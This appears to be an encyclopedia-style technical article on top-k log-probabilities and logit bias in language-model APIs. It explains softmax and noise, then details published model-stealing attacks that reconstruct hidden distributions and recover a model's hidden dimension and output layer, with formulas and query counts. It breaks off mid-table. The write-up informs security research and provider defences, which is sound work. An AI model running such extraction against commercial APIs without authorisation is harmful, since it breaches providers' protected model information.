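# Top-k log-probabilities and logit bias as an intermediate tier of model access

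## The next-token distribution and the API parameters that expose it

Top-k log-probabilities and logit bias are two features of the interfaces (APIs) through which outside programs send prompts to companies' language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before producing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Most users see only the token that the software picks. An API with top-k log-probabilities also returns the k most likely tokens at each step, each with the natural logarithm of its probability. An API with logit bias lets the user make specific tokens more or less likely before the software picks one.

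A user with access to top-k log-probabilities and logit bias can learn more about a model than someone who sees only its text, but far less than someone who has its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Developers use the extra information for routine tasks, such as deciding when to trust an answer. Others have used it to measure parts of commercial models that the owners keep secret, and providers have since restricted access.

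### From a prompt to a probability for every token

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes the computation in two steps. The model first turns the prompt *p* into an internal vector *g(p)* of *h* numbers, where *h* is the hidden dimension. It then multiplies this vector by the output layer, a matrix **W** with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, called a logit. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. The LLaMA models have between 4,096 and 8,192 hidden dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000.

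A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole list into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the sum:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, the prompt is "The sky today is", and the logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The right-hand columns of the table show what happens when the user adds 3 to the logit of "red".

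| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Logit with bias | Probability with bias | Log-probability with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 2 | 0.644 | −0.440 | 2 | 0.399 | −0.918 |
| grey | 1 | 0.237 | −1.440 | 1 | 0.147 | −1.918 |
| blue | 0 | 0.087 | −2.440 | 0 | 0.054 | −2.918 |
| red | −1 | 0.032 | −3.440 | 2 | 0.399 | −0.918 |

Each log-probability in the unbiased columns is the logit minus 2.440, the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits (*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, 2026), so the log-probabilities preserve those differences but not the logits' absolute level. Logits of 102, 101, 100 and 99 would give exactly the same probabilities. In ideal arithmetic, no number of log-probabilities can determine the constant shared by all the logits. However, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through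 Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that the rounding that occurs when a computer adds a bias can reveal this constant. Under their assumptions, they recover a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 token queries.

A log-probability of 0 means certainty. Log-probabilities are convenient for longer text because the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so there is no need to multiply probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived recipe for developers, recommends using this sum to score and rank outputs.

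When sampling, the software divides every logit by the temperature *T* before applying softmax. A *T* below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a *T* above 1 flattens it. At *T* = 0.5, the probability of "clear" rises from 0.644 to 0.865 and that of "red" falls to 0.002. At *T* = 2, the probabilities are 0.455 and 0.102. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. As *T* approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why a temperature of 0 in practice means "always take the top token".

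The user may not see these altered figures. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines log-probabilities at *T* = 1, whatever temperature the sampler uses. According to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text*, the V1 engine of vLLM, a model-serving program, also computes them from the raw output, before temperature scaling. Under that convention, a user who sets the temperature to 0 will always get "clear" but will still see its log-probability reported as −0.440.

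### The top-k list and logit bias

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, gives the current definitions. The top_logprobs parameter takes an integer from 0 to 20 and sets the maximum number of most likely tokens that the API returns at each position, though it may return fewer. If the sampled token is outside the top 20, the API returns −9999.0 instead of its log-probability. This value indicates only that the token was very unlikely.

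With *k* = 2, the user in the example sees "clear" at −0.440 and "grey" at −1.440. Exponentiating gives probabilities of 0.644 and 0.237, which sum to 0.881, so the hidden tail mass, the total probability of all unlisted tokens, is 0.119. The user knows this total exactly but cannot tell how it is divided. With a real vocabulary, almost all of it could belong to one token or it could be spread over tens of thousands, and the list would be the same.

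Logit bias is a number from −100 to 100 that the user assigns to a token and OpenAI adds to the token's logit before sampling. A bias of *b* multiplies the odds of the biased token against any other by *e* to the power *b*. A bias of 1 multiplies them by about 2.7 and a bias of 3 by about 20. A bias of −100 effectively bans the token, and a bias of 100 effectively forces its selection. Carlini and colleagues recorded a limit of 300 biased tokens per request on OpenAI's API.

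In the example, a bias of +3 raises the logit of "red" from −1 to 2, level with "clear", and each token then has a probability of about 0.40. If the API computes its list after adding the bias, "red" replaces "grey" in the top-2 list, and "red" and "clear" each have a log-probability of −0.918. By subtracting the 3, the user can tell how far below "clear" the previously hidden "red" started. A user can rebuild whole distributions with this method, but it requires the API to follow that order, as Carlini and colleagues assume in their model of the interface. OpenAI's definition mentions only sampling and doesn't specify the order.

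### Four levels of access

*Language Model Inversion* (2023) distinguishes APIs that return samples or the top five log-probabilities from access to the full probability vector. These are three increasing levels of access, and having the weights is a fourth.

| Level of access | What the user sees | One thing it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The tokens that the sampler picked | Estimating a probability by repeating a question and counting the answers |
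| Top-k list, with or without logit bias | The text, plus the k most likely tokens and their log-probabilities at each position; with bias, also the effect of raising or lowering chosen tokens | Sending low-probability answers to a human reviewer |
| Full distribution | The probability or logit of every token in the vocabulary at each position | Mixing the predictions of two models token by token |
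| Weights | Every parameter and every intermediate result | Retraining the model, or running it without the provider |

A top-4 list gives the probability of "red", 0.032, in one call. A user with text-only access has to estimate it by sending the same prompt repeatedly. The token appears about three times in every hundred calls, so getting the standard error down to a tenth of the true value takes roughly 3,000 calls.

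Full-distribution access matters for methods that combine two models' whole distributions at every step, because two top-20 lists may share few tokens and neither gives values for tokens outside it. This access is also rarely sold. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned the complete logit vector. In practice, most people who have full-distribution access run an open-weight model themselves, so they also have the weights.

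The boundaries between these levels are not strict. Chen and Gong consider APIs that accept a logit bias but return no probabilities, which places them somewhere between text-only access and a top-k list. A user with both a top-k list and a logit bias can sometimes recover the full distribution.

### Log-probabilities of the prompt

Some interfaces return log-probabilities for tokens that the user supplied, as well as for tokens that the model generated. FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, a manual page from a maker of AI chips, gives the two separate names. It describes generated-token values as the OpenAI standard and prompt-token values as an extension from vLLM.

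Prompt log-probabilities give a user considerably more access than log-probabilities for generated tokens alone, which cover only the text the sampler produced and a few likely alternatives at each position. A user with prompt log-probabilities can submit any text and learn how probable the model makes each token of it. For example, the earlier top-2 list omits "red", but if the user submits "The sky today is red" as the prompt, the API returns −3.440 for the last token, with no bias and no sampling. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary would yield the full distribution at that position, using one call per token.

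OpenAI's *Create completion* lists a parameter called echo, part of an older interface, which returns the prompt along with the completion. In *Possible bug?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user turned echo on, requested zero new tokens, and submitted the sentence "Is this a bug?" to the since-retired model text-davinci-003. The API returned an empty value for the first token, which has nothing before it to condition on, and log-probabilities of −4.275, −1.375, −3.629 and −0.977 for the rest. These sum to −10.256, so the model's probability for the rest of the sentence, given the first token, was about 1 in 28,000. A user could score another phrasing the same way and compare the two.

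Google once offered a narrower version. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) sent up to four candidate answers to the scoring APIs of the Google models LaMDA, PaLM and Flan-PaLM, and received log-probabilities for only those candidates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no such service, so the paper used a bias of 100 on every candidate to force them all into the returned list. This workaround is reasonable, but it changes the returned values if the API computes them after applying the bias. In that case, a bias of 100 on both "blue" and "red" would return probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269 where the true ones are 0.087 and 0.032. The ratio between the candidates stays the same, but the user can no longer tell whether some other answer was more likely.

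### Rounding, noise and spelling

The returned log-probabilities are less precise than their seven or eight decimal places suggest. In OpenAI's archived recipe, gpt-4o-mini completes "My least favorite TV show", and the list shows " is" and "My" tied at −0.70817715, with " was" exactly 4.125 lower. Within each list the recipe prints, the values differ by multiples of 0.125. In another forum thread, *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a user replying reports coarse values from newer models generally and wonders whether the underlying number format or deliberate obfuscation causes them.

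The number format is the likelier explanation. Softmax shifts all logits by the same constant, so *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) searches for a shift that puts 20 returned values back onto numbers that a given format can represent. By this test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have logits in 32-bit precision, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have them in BF16, a 16-bit format. BF16 stores seven binary digits after the leading one, so its neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. Rounding to this spacing may produce a tie between tokens whose odds differ by up to 13 per cent.

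Rounding error can be worse when logits are large. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* gives the example of two logits, 0 and 1, with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Subtracting 1,025 from both logits should leave the probabilities unchanged, but BF16 rounds both results to −1,024, which makes the probabilities equal.

Returned values also vary between identical calls. The user who submitted "Is this a bug?" sent it twice, and the second set of values summed to −10.252. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and found that the log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages. They attribute this noise to the other requests a server processes in the same batch, which affect the arithmetic, and to differences between the machines that handle successive calls.

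*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the effect on four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, running each configuration 50 times on a single processor. Across the runs, the probability changed by less than 0.01 percentage points for about 90 per cent of the top-10 tokens and by 5 percentage points for roughly 1 per cent. The large changes occurred in tokens with mid-range probabilities, although the logits varied by similar amounts for all tokens.

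This follows from softmax. A small change in a token's logit changes its probability by about *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so a nudge of 0.1 moves the probability of "clear" by 0.023 and that of "red" by only 0.003. The same nudge moves the log-probability of "red" by nearly the full 0.1, which is more than it moves that of "clear". Users of raw log-probabilities should therefore expect the most noise at the tail of the list. Fu and colleagues note that this noise, unlike temperature, can reorder tokens. It can also push a token near the bottom of the list off it between calls. Their single-processor set-up was meant as a best case, so a commercial service may well be noisier.

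Serving a model at lower precision can have a similar effect. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that rounding the weights of a 28-layer model to an 8-bit format shifted the logits by up to about one unit. A change of that size might put "grey" ahead of "clear", which leads it by exactly one logit, but would not displace a token that leads by several.

The last difficulty is that the list gives probabilities for tokens, while users usually want the probability of an answer, which can be written with different tokens. In OpenAI's recipe for classifying headlines, "Technology" appears twice in the same top-2 list, presumably as two tokens that differ in a space, and another list has "Politics" followed by the fragment "Polit". In *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a user who wanted a score from 1 to 10 found "8", " eight", " Eight", " acht"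 and " ocho" as separate entries. The probability of the answer *eight* is the sum of the probabilities of all these variants. If an answer is several tokens long, the token probabilities must be multiplied for each way of writing it before the results are added. Some variants may be missing from the list, which has at most 20 entries per position. A bias or a ban also acts on only one token and doesn't apply to its variants.

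## What a top-k list hides and how logit bias can uncover it

A top-k list shows that no hidden token is more likely than the last one listed, but many different distributions would produce the same list. For a time, users of some commercial APIs could work out the true distribution by adding a logit bias and reading the list again.

### How much the list leaves out

In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider all the distributions that fit what an API has returned and ask how far apart two of them can be. They measure this with total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the next token being in the same group of tokens.

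In the four-token example, the top-2 list leaves a probability of 0.119 to be split between "blue" and "red". One of the two most distant candidates gives all of it to "blue", and the other gives all of it to "red". They agree on the listed tokens and differ by 0.119 on each hidden one, so the distance between them, which is half the sum of these differences, is 0.119. The user's uncertainty about the distribution therefore equals the hidden tail mass.

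The same is true in most real cases, because it requires only enough hidden tokens for two candidates to place the tail on entirely different ones. Suppose the hidden tail mass is 0.176 and the 20th token has a probability of 0.001. No hidden token can be more probable than the 20th, so at least 176 tokens must share the tail. Two separate groups therefore need 352 tokens, and a modern vocabulary has over 100,000. The rule fails when very few tokens are hidden. In the example, a top-3 list leaves only "red" in the tail, so the user can find its probability by subtracting the three listed probabilities from 1.

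The figure of 0.176 is the average hidden tail mass that Nie and colleagues measured at *k* = 20, over 3,200 prompt positions on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model that they had fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. *HALT* (2026), which uses log-probabilities to detect false statements in model output, reports much thinner tails. Across 12 models, the tokens outside the top 20 held between 0.003 and 0.05 of the probability. The two papers used different models and text, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters may well spread its probability over more tokens than a larger one. The kind of position probably matters too. *Language Model Inversion* looked at the token that follows a complete instruction, where an answer could begin in many ways, and found that the tokens outside even the top 1,000 held 0.02 of the probability on average. A developer who needs to know the tail for a particular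 application can compute it from the returned list alone.

Many programs ignore the tail and divide each listed probability by the sum of the list. In the example, this turns 0.644 and 0.237 into 0.731 and 0.269. The total variation distance between the result and the true distribution is again exactly the hidden tail mass, but rescaling can distort other quantities more. Entropy, the average negative log-probability and a common measure of a model's uncertainty, is 0.95 for the full distribution in the example but 0.58 for the rescaled list. *HALT* computes its entropy features from rescaled lists, on the grounds that the top 20 tokens closely approximate the whole vocabulary. That reasoning is fair for total variation distance but less safe for entropy, because a tail of 0.05 spread evenly over 1,000 tokens would still contribute about 0.5.

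Repeating the call uncovers little of the tail. Because of noise, the lists from several identical calls together contain slightly more than *k* different tokens. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) counted the distinct tokens at 1,500 positions per model with *k* = 20, and the combined lists stayed far below 40 tokens. A user can request a longer list, but only up to the provider's limit. The services that Chauvin and colleagues tested through the marketplace OpenRouter returned 5, 8 or 20 log-probabilities.

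### When the API returns only relative scores

An API could reveal less by returning the listed tokens' logits without the constant that turns them into probabilities. The user would learn that "grey" is one logit below "clear" but not the combined probability of the two tokens. Nie and colleagues focus mainly on this harder case and derive an exact formula for it.

Let *V* be the size of the vocabulary, *τ* the lowest listed logit, and *Z*<sub>A</sub> the sum of *e* to the power of each listed logit. Call *e* to the power of a token's logit its weight. Each hidden token has a weight between 0 and *e*<sup>τ</sup>, so the *V* − *k* hidden tokens together have a weight *Y* between 0 and (*V* − *k*)*e*<sup>τ</sup>. The hidden tail mass is *Y*/(*Z*<sub>A</sub> + *Y*), which grows with *Y*. Its largest possible value is therefore

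$$U_k = \frac{(V-k)\,e^{\tau}}{Z_A + (V-k)\,e^{\tau}}$$

*U<sub>k</sub>* is also the largest distance between two candidates. If their tail masses are *t* and *s*, their probabilities for the listed tokens differ by |*t* − *s*| in total, because those tokens have the same proportions in both. Their probabilities for the hidden tokens differ by at most *t* + *s* in total. The distance is half the sum of these two differences, so it is at most the larger of *t* and *s*, which cannot exceed *U<sub>k</sub>*. The distance equals *U<sub>k</sub>* when one candidate gives the hidden tokens no probability and the other gives each of them the same probability as the last listed token.

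For the top-2 list in the example, *Z*<sub>A</sub> is *e*² + *e*, or 10.107, and the two hidden tokens can add at most 2*e*, or 5.437. Their combined probability is therefore at most 5.437/15.544, or 0.350. If they add nothing, "clear" and "grey" have probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. If they add the maximum, "clear" has 0.475 and each of the other three tokens has 0.175. The actual tail probability is 0.119, which is between the limits of 0 and 0.350.

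With a real vocabulary, the bound is close to 1. On Qwen3-0.6B, which has 151,936 tokens, Nie and colleagues found that it averaged 0.984 at *k* = 5, 0.908 at *k* = 20 and 0.809 at *k* = 100. On Llama-3.2-1B, which has 128,256 tokens, it averaged 0.942 at *k* = 20. The bound is high because so many tokens are hidden. For example, if the 20th token on Qwen3-0.6B's list has one ten-thousandth of the listed tokens' combined weight, 151,916 hidden tokens of that same weight would together outweigh the list by 15 to 1, giving a bound of 0.94.

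No language model is likely to produce such a distribution. Logits normally keep falling after the 20th token, and most of the vocabulary is far less likely than that token. This is why the bound can average 0.908 on a model whose hidden tail mass averages 0.176. The bound reflects what the user cannot rule out from the list alone, whereas the tail mass is the probability actually missing from it. Nie and colleagues' statement that the vast majority of the distribution is ambiguous at *k* = 20 applies only to an API that withholds the constant. When an API returns proper log-probabilities, as OpenAI's does, their corollary reduces the uncertainty to the tail mass.

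The difference matters to a user who must settle on one guess. Nie and colleagues score guesses by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the guess's log-probability falls short of the true one. If a guess assigns the hidden tokens zero probability and one of them can occur, the penalty is infinite, so a cautious user reserves some probability for them. In the example, reserving 0.136 protects best against the two extremes and limits the penalty to 0.146 in either case. With a bound of 0.908, the best amount to reserve is 0.416, more than twice the average tail. The penalty can then still reach 0.538, and no method can guarantee a smaller one from that list alone.

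A user can narrow the range with outside knowledge. If the provider built its model by fine-tuning an open-weight one, and the user knows which one, the user can compute the original model's logits for the hidden tokens. Assuming that fine-tuning raised none of these logits by more than 1 lowers the bound on the Qwen model from 0.908 to 0.492. Assuming a limit of 5 lowers it to 0.752. However, the user cannot check either assumption on hidden tokens, and Nie and colleagues' fine-tuning exceeded even the limit of 5 at 21 per cent of positions.

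### Logit bias on its own

Logit bias can be useful even without log-probabilities. To make a model choose among fixed labels, a developer adds 100 to the logit of each label's token and requests a single token of output. Because each label gets the same bias, their relative probabilities don't change. With "blue" and "red" from the example as the labels, the API would return "blue" about 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at a temperature of 0.

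Banning a token with a bias of −100 redistributes its probability among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. Banning "clear" raises "grey" from 0.237 to 0.665, "blue" from 0.087 to 0.245 and "red" from 0.032 to 0.090. Researchers have used logit bias to constrain what a model writes and to make its output resemble that of a fine-tuned model. Carlini and colleagues cite such published uses as a reason for providers not to remove the parameter altogether.

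One limitation is that the same bias applies to every position in the output. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) reports this limitation in OpenAI's API, which it used to search for prompts that make a model produce chosen text. If a developer raises "blue" and "red" by 100 and allows ten tokens of output, the model will probably produce ten colour words in a row, because the token that ends the text was not raised too. The paper's workaround is to request one token at a time, append it to the prompt and choose a new bias for the next position, so a string of ten tokens takes ten calls.

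Words made of several tokens are harder to control. Suppose a vocabulary has no single token for "Politics" and the model writes it as "Polit" followed by "ics". Banning "Polit" also blocks any other word that starts with that token, and banning "ics" interferes with unrelated words that end with it. Forcing a choice between such labels takes one call per token, and two labels with the same first token remain tied after the first call. A developer can avoid most of these problems by asking the model to answer with a letter or digit that stands for each label. The limit of 300 biased tokens also makes it hard to ban a large part of the vocabulary, such as every token in a particular script.

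### Combining the bias with the list

In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned up to five log-probabilities per position and computed them after adding the user's logit bias. A user could therefore bring any token into the list by raising its bias. The bias distorted the returned values, but the user could correct for this.

The simplest correction in Carlini and colleagues uses a reference token *R*, normally the most likely one. The user adds a bias *B* to a hidden token *i* and reads the log-probabilities of both. Let *z* be the original logits, *y* the returned log-probabilities, and *S* the softmax denominator after the bias. Then

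$$y_i = z_i + B - \log S, \qquad y_R = z_R - \log S$$

Both tokens come from the same call, so log *S* is the same in both equations. Subtracting the first from the second removes it:

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

In the example, a bias of 3 on "red" gives both "clear" and "red" a log-probability of −0.918. The formula then gives −0.918 + 0.918 + 3 = 3, which is the true gap between their logits of 2 and −1. Carlini and colleagues print the formula with *B* subtracted. That would give −3, implying that "red" is more likely than "clear", so the printed sign must be a mistake.

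With a list of five, the user can raise four tokens at once and leave the fifth place for the reference, which stays on the list because it is the most likely unbiased token. Each call gives four logits relative to the reference, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 calls. Applying softmax to these relative logits produces the full distribution.

Each call needs at least one input token and one output token. Carlini and colleagues counted another seven tokens of overhead per call on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which brings one complete distribution to about 225,000 tokens. To use fewer tokens per logit, they took advantage of the fact that the same bias applies throughout a generation. They gave one token the largest bias, so that the model produced it repeatedly, and gave four others a slightly smaller bias that kept them on the list. A call with *m* output tokens then returned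 four logits at each of *m* positions. Because the preceding text differs at each position, this doesn't speed up the reconstruction of a single distribution, but it helps when the user needs logits for many prompts, as the methods for measuring a model's output layer do.

The reference token takes up one of the five places. A second method avoids this by using the fact that the original probabilities sum to 1. If the user raises *k* tokens by the same bias *B* and the API returns biased probabilities *q* for them, the original probability of token *i* is

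$$p_i = \frac{e^{-B} q_i}{1 - (1 - e^{-B}) \sum_j q_j}$$

where the sum covers the *k* raised tokens. Raising "blue" and "red" by 3 in the example gives biased probabilities of 0.534 and 0.197. Putting these into the formula returns 0.087 and 0.032, the true values. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reached the same rate of *k* tokens per call independently and estimated 20,000 calls for a full distribution.

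In practice, this method performs worse than the one with a reference token. It depends on the gap between the raised tokens' total probability and 1, which a large bias nearly eliminates. With a bias of 25 on "red" alone, its log-probability would be about −0.0000000004, which 32-bit arithmetic may well round to zero. If the bias is too small, the token doesn't reach the list. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* solved this by estimating each token's log-probability in advance and setting the bias to cancel it, which brings the token's probability to roughly one half. Without such an estimate, a user can start with a small bias and raise it only for tokens that have not yet appeared, though this takes extra calls.

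### Recovering a hidden token from the top token alone

Carlini and colleagues also asked whether a provider could stop them by tightening the limits. They considered an API that returns only the most likely token's log-probability and accepts only biases of 0 or −1. A bias of −1 cannot lift a hidden token onto the list, but it reduces that token's contribution to the softmax denominator, which makes the top token slightly more likely.

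Let *p* be the hidden token's original probability. A bias of −1 multiplies its weight by 1/*e*, so the denominator shrinks by a factor of 1 − (1 − 1/*e*)*p*. If *y* and *y*′ are the top token's log-probabilities before and after the bias, then

$$p = \frac{1 - e^{\,y - y'}}{1 - 1/e}$$

In the example, a bias of −1 on "red" moves the log-probability of "clear" from −0.4402 to −0.4197. The formula's numerator is then 0.0203 and its denominator 0.632, so the probability of "red" is 0.032. The paper's main text calls this result a log-probability, but it is a probability. To get the probability of every token in the vocabulary, the user needs one call without a bias and one more for each token.

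The method is imprecise for the least likely tokens because the top token's log-probability changes by only about 0.63 times *p*, the hidden token's probability. If *p* is one in a million, the change is about 0.0000006, which is far smaller than the noise between identical calls on a commercial service.

### Searching with no log-probabilities at all

A user who sees only text can still measure logits by using logit bias. *Language Model Inversion* describes the basic procedure. The user sets the temperature to 0 and searches for the smallest bias that makes the model output a chosen token. That bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit.

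For "red", a search over biases from 0 to 100 would start at 50. "Red" ranks first at 50, and again at 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125. At 1.5625, "clear" ranks first, so the gap lies between 1.5625 and 3.125. Each further call halves this interval, which closes in on 3. Ten calls narrow the range from 100 to about 0.1, and each additional bit of precision takes one more call. The user then repeats the search for every token in the vocabulary.

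*Language Model Inversion* tested the procedure on a simulated API built around the open-weight model Llama-2 7B. It recovered useful parts of the distribution in fewer calls than repeated sampling, since very unlikely tokens almost never turn up in samples. The searches for different tokens are independent, so a user can run them in parallel. The method fails for a token more than 100 logits below the top token, because the largest permitted bias cannot raise it that far. For most models, Carlini and colleagues found no such tokens on the prompts they used.

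Carlini and colleagues made the search need far fewer calls by biasing up to 300 tokens in each one. If token *a* ranks first, its logit plus its bias must be at least as high as that of every other token. One answer thus gives hundreds of inequalities, and each new call narrows the range of logits that satisfies all of them. In their first version, the user sets the biases so that the midpoints of all the tokens' remaining ranges are equal once the biases are added. Some tokens then rank first much more often than others, so many answers are predictable and carry little information. Their improved version chooses biases that bring the tokens closer to having equal chances of ranking first.

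The following table gives their measurements. Each additional bit of precision halves the error. The last column is the number of queries per logit multiplied by a vocabulary size of 100,000.

| Method | Log-probabilities the API returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens compared with a reference | Top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
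| Five tokens without a reference | Top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| Bias of −1, top token only | Top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | None | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Search with many tokens, middle of each range | None | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Search with many tokens, balanced winners | None | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

In the second row, numerical instability more than tripled the number of queries the method needed. In theory, it needs 0.2 queries per logit, but Carlini and colleagues had to repeat many calls with a different bias.

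The best text-only method is close to the limit for this kind of search. An answer that names one of 300 tokens carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 300, or about 8.2, bits of information. Carlini and colleagues use this to calculate the minimum number of queries needed. At 18 bits of precision, their formula gives about 3.0 queries per logit, compared with the 3.7 they achieved. The calculation assumes that logits are spread evenly over their range. Real logits cluster together, and a search that used this fact might need fewer queries.

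### Why the combined method no longer works

The first three methods in the table work only if the API adds the bias before computing the log-probabilities it returns. OpenAI changed its API after Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, and *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* states that, as of March 2024, the bias had no effect on the returned list.

The bias now changes which token the API picks but leaves the list unchanged. A user who adds 3 to "red" with *k* = 2 still receives "clear" at −0.440 and "grey" at −1.440, so there is no value for "red" to compare with the reference. The method with a bias of −1 also fails. The top token's log-probability is the same before and after the bias, so the formula gives every hidden token a probability of zero.

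A user can add 100 to a hidden token's logit so that OpenAI's API selects it, but this does not reveal the token's log-probability. Under OpenAI's current definition, the log-probability returned with a selected token is −9999.0 if that token is outside the top 20.

The searches in the last three rows of the table still work in principle, since they rely only on the selected token. A user can also convert their results into true log-probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to do this with an API that offers a logit bias, a temperature of 0 and the top token's log-probability. The user finds the smallest bias that makes the model select the hidden token, then subtracts it from the top token's unbiased log-probability. For "red", this gives −0.440 − 3 = −3.440. The paper adds the bias instead, which is incorrect.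 On Carlini and colleagues' figures, a full distribution would now take about 370,000 calls, up from 25,000. Noise would also make the result less precise, because the two leading tokens are almost tied near the required bias and identical calls may return either one.

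## Recovering the hidden dimension and the output layer

A user who can reconstruct full distributions for many prompts can also measure part of the model. In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues determined the hidden dimension of five OpenAI models from their API output. For two of the models, they also recovered the output layer, up to a transformation that the outputs cannot reveal.

### Why logit vectors occupy so few dimensions

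For each prompt, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes a logit vector, a list of 100,000 logits. The logits cannot vary independently, because the model computes them all from the *h* numbers in its internal vector. The logit vector is a weighted sum of the output layer's *h* columns, with these numbers as the weights. All possible logit vectors therefore lie in a subspace of at most *h* dimensions, just as all combinations of two arrows lie in one plane.

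The following toy model has five tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. The internal vector for each prompt is in brackets.

| Token | Row of the output layer | Logit for prompt A (2, 1) | Logit for prompt B (1, 3) | Logit for prompt C (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| grey | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| blue | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| red | 2, −1 | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| green | −1, 1 | −1 | 2 | −4 |

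For "red" and prompt A, the calculation is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. In every row, the logit for prompt C is twice the logit for prompt A minus the logit for prompt B. A user who sees only the logits can work out the multipliers, 2 and −1, from the rows for "clear" and "grey" and use them to predict the other three logits for prompt C.

The same is true of a real model once the user has *h* logit vectors, none of which is a combination of the others. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered this method for commercial models. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they use it to rebuild distributions faster. With the *h* full vectors, a user can measure *h* logits for a new prompt and calculate the rest. For a hidden dimension of 4,096 and an API that returns five log-probabilities, they estimate 800 calls per new distribution, compared with at least 20,000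 without this method.

Real APIs return log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by an offset that is the same for every token but changes from prompt to prompt. Subtracting each vector's average from all its entries removes the offset, and the resulting vectors still lie in a subspace of at most *h* dimensions.

### Counting the dimensions

To measure *h*, the user collects logit vectors for many random prompts, puts them side by side in a matrix and computes its singular values. These measure, in descending order, how far the vectors extend in each of a series of perpendicular directions. A value of zero means that the vectors do not extend in that direction, so the number of nonzero values is the number of dimensions they occupy. The three toy vectors have singular values of 9.84, 6.10 and 0, which correctly indicates two dimensions.

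The user doesn't know the hidden dimension *h*, so they have to keep adding prompts until the number of substantial singular values stops rising. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. Every singular value was substantial until they used more than 2,048 prompts, after which the number of substantial values stayed at 2,048. Rounding kept the remaining values from being exactly zero, so the method uses the largest ratio between consecutive singular values to find the cutoff. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) found that the values fell by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th in a noise-free toy model with 64 dimensions.

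The user can record logits for only some of the tokens. As long as the selection is the same for every prompt and has more than *h* tokens, the shortened vectors still occupy *h* dimensions. The user needs three tokens to show that the toy model has only two dimensions, because vectors of two numbers never occupy more than two dimensions, whatever the model.

For *h* = 2,048, a user therefore needs the logits of slightly more than 2,048 tokens on each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, or about 4.2 million logits in total. If the user applies logit bias to bring four hidden tokens into the top-k list in each call, collecting these logits takes about one million calls. Collecting complete logit vectors for the same prompts, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would take about 51 million calls.

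A top-20 list without logit bias cannot replace these measurements, because each new prompt adds the *h* unknown entries of its internal vector and the API returns only 20 values to determine them.

### Results on open and commercial models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open-weight models. It gave the correct hidden dimension for Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA 7B (both 4,096) and for LLaMA 65B (8,192). Its estimate was one too low for GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B.

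The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768 but gave 757. Carlini and colleagues examined the model's final internal vectors for 10,000 queries and found that they spanned only 757 dimensions. At higher numerical precision the vectors spanned all 768, but the last dozen or so dimensions were much weaker than the others. The method thus measures how many dimensions a model noticeably uses, which can be fewer than *h*.

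Khilar shows that the gap could in principle be much larger. One of his toy models has a hidden dimension of 64 but receives only eight-dimensional content, which it passes through a block of 32 nonlinear units. The method returned 40 instead of 64, with no sign of an error. None of the larger models Carlini and colleagues tested had a gap like this.

They then measured five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right but asked them not to publish the figures for the GPT-3.5 models.

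| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of measuring it | Cost of recovering the output layer |
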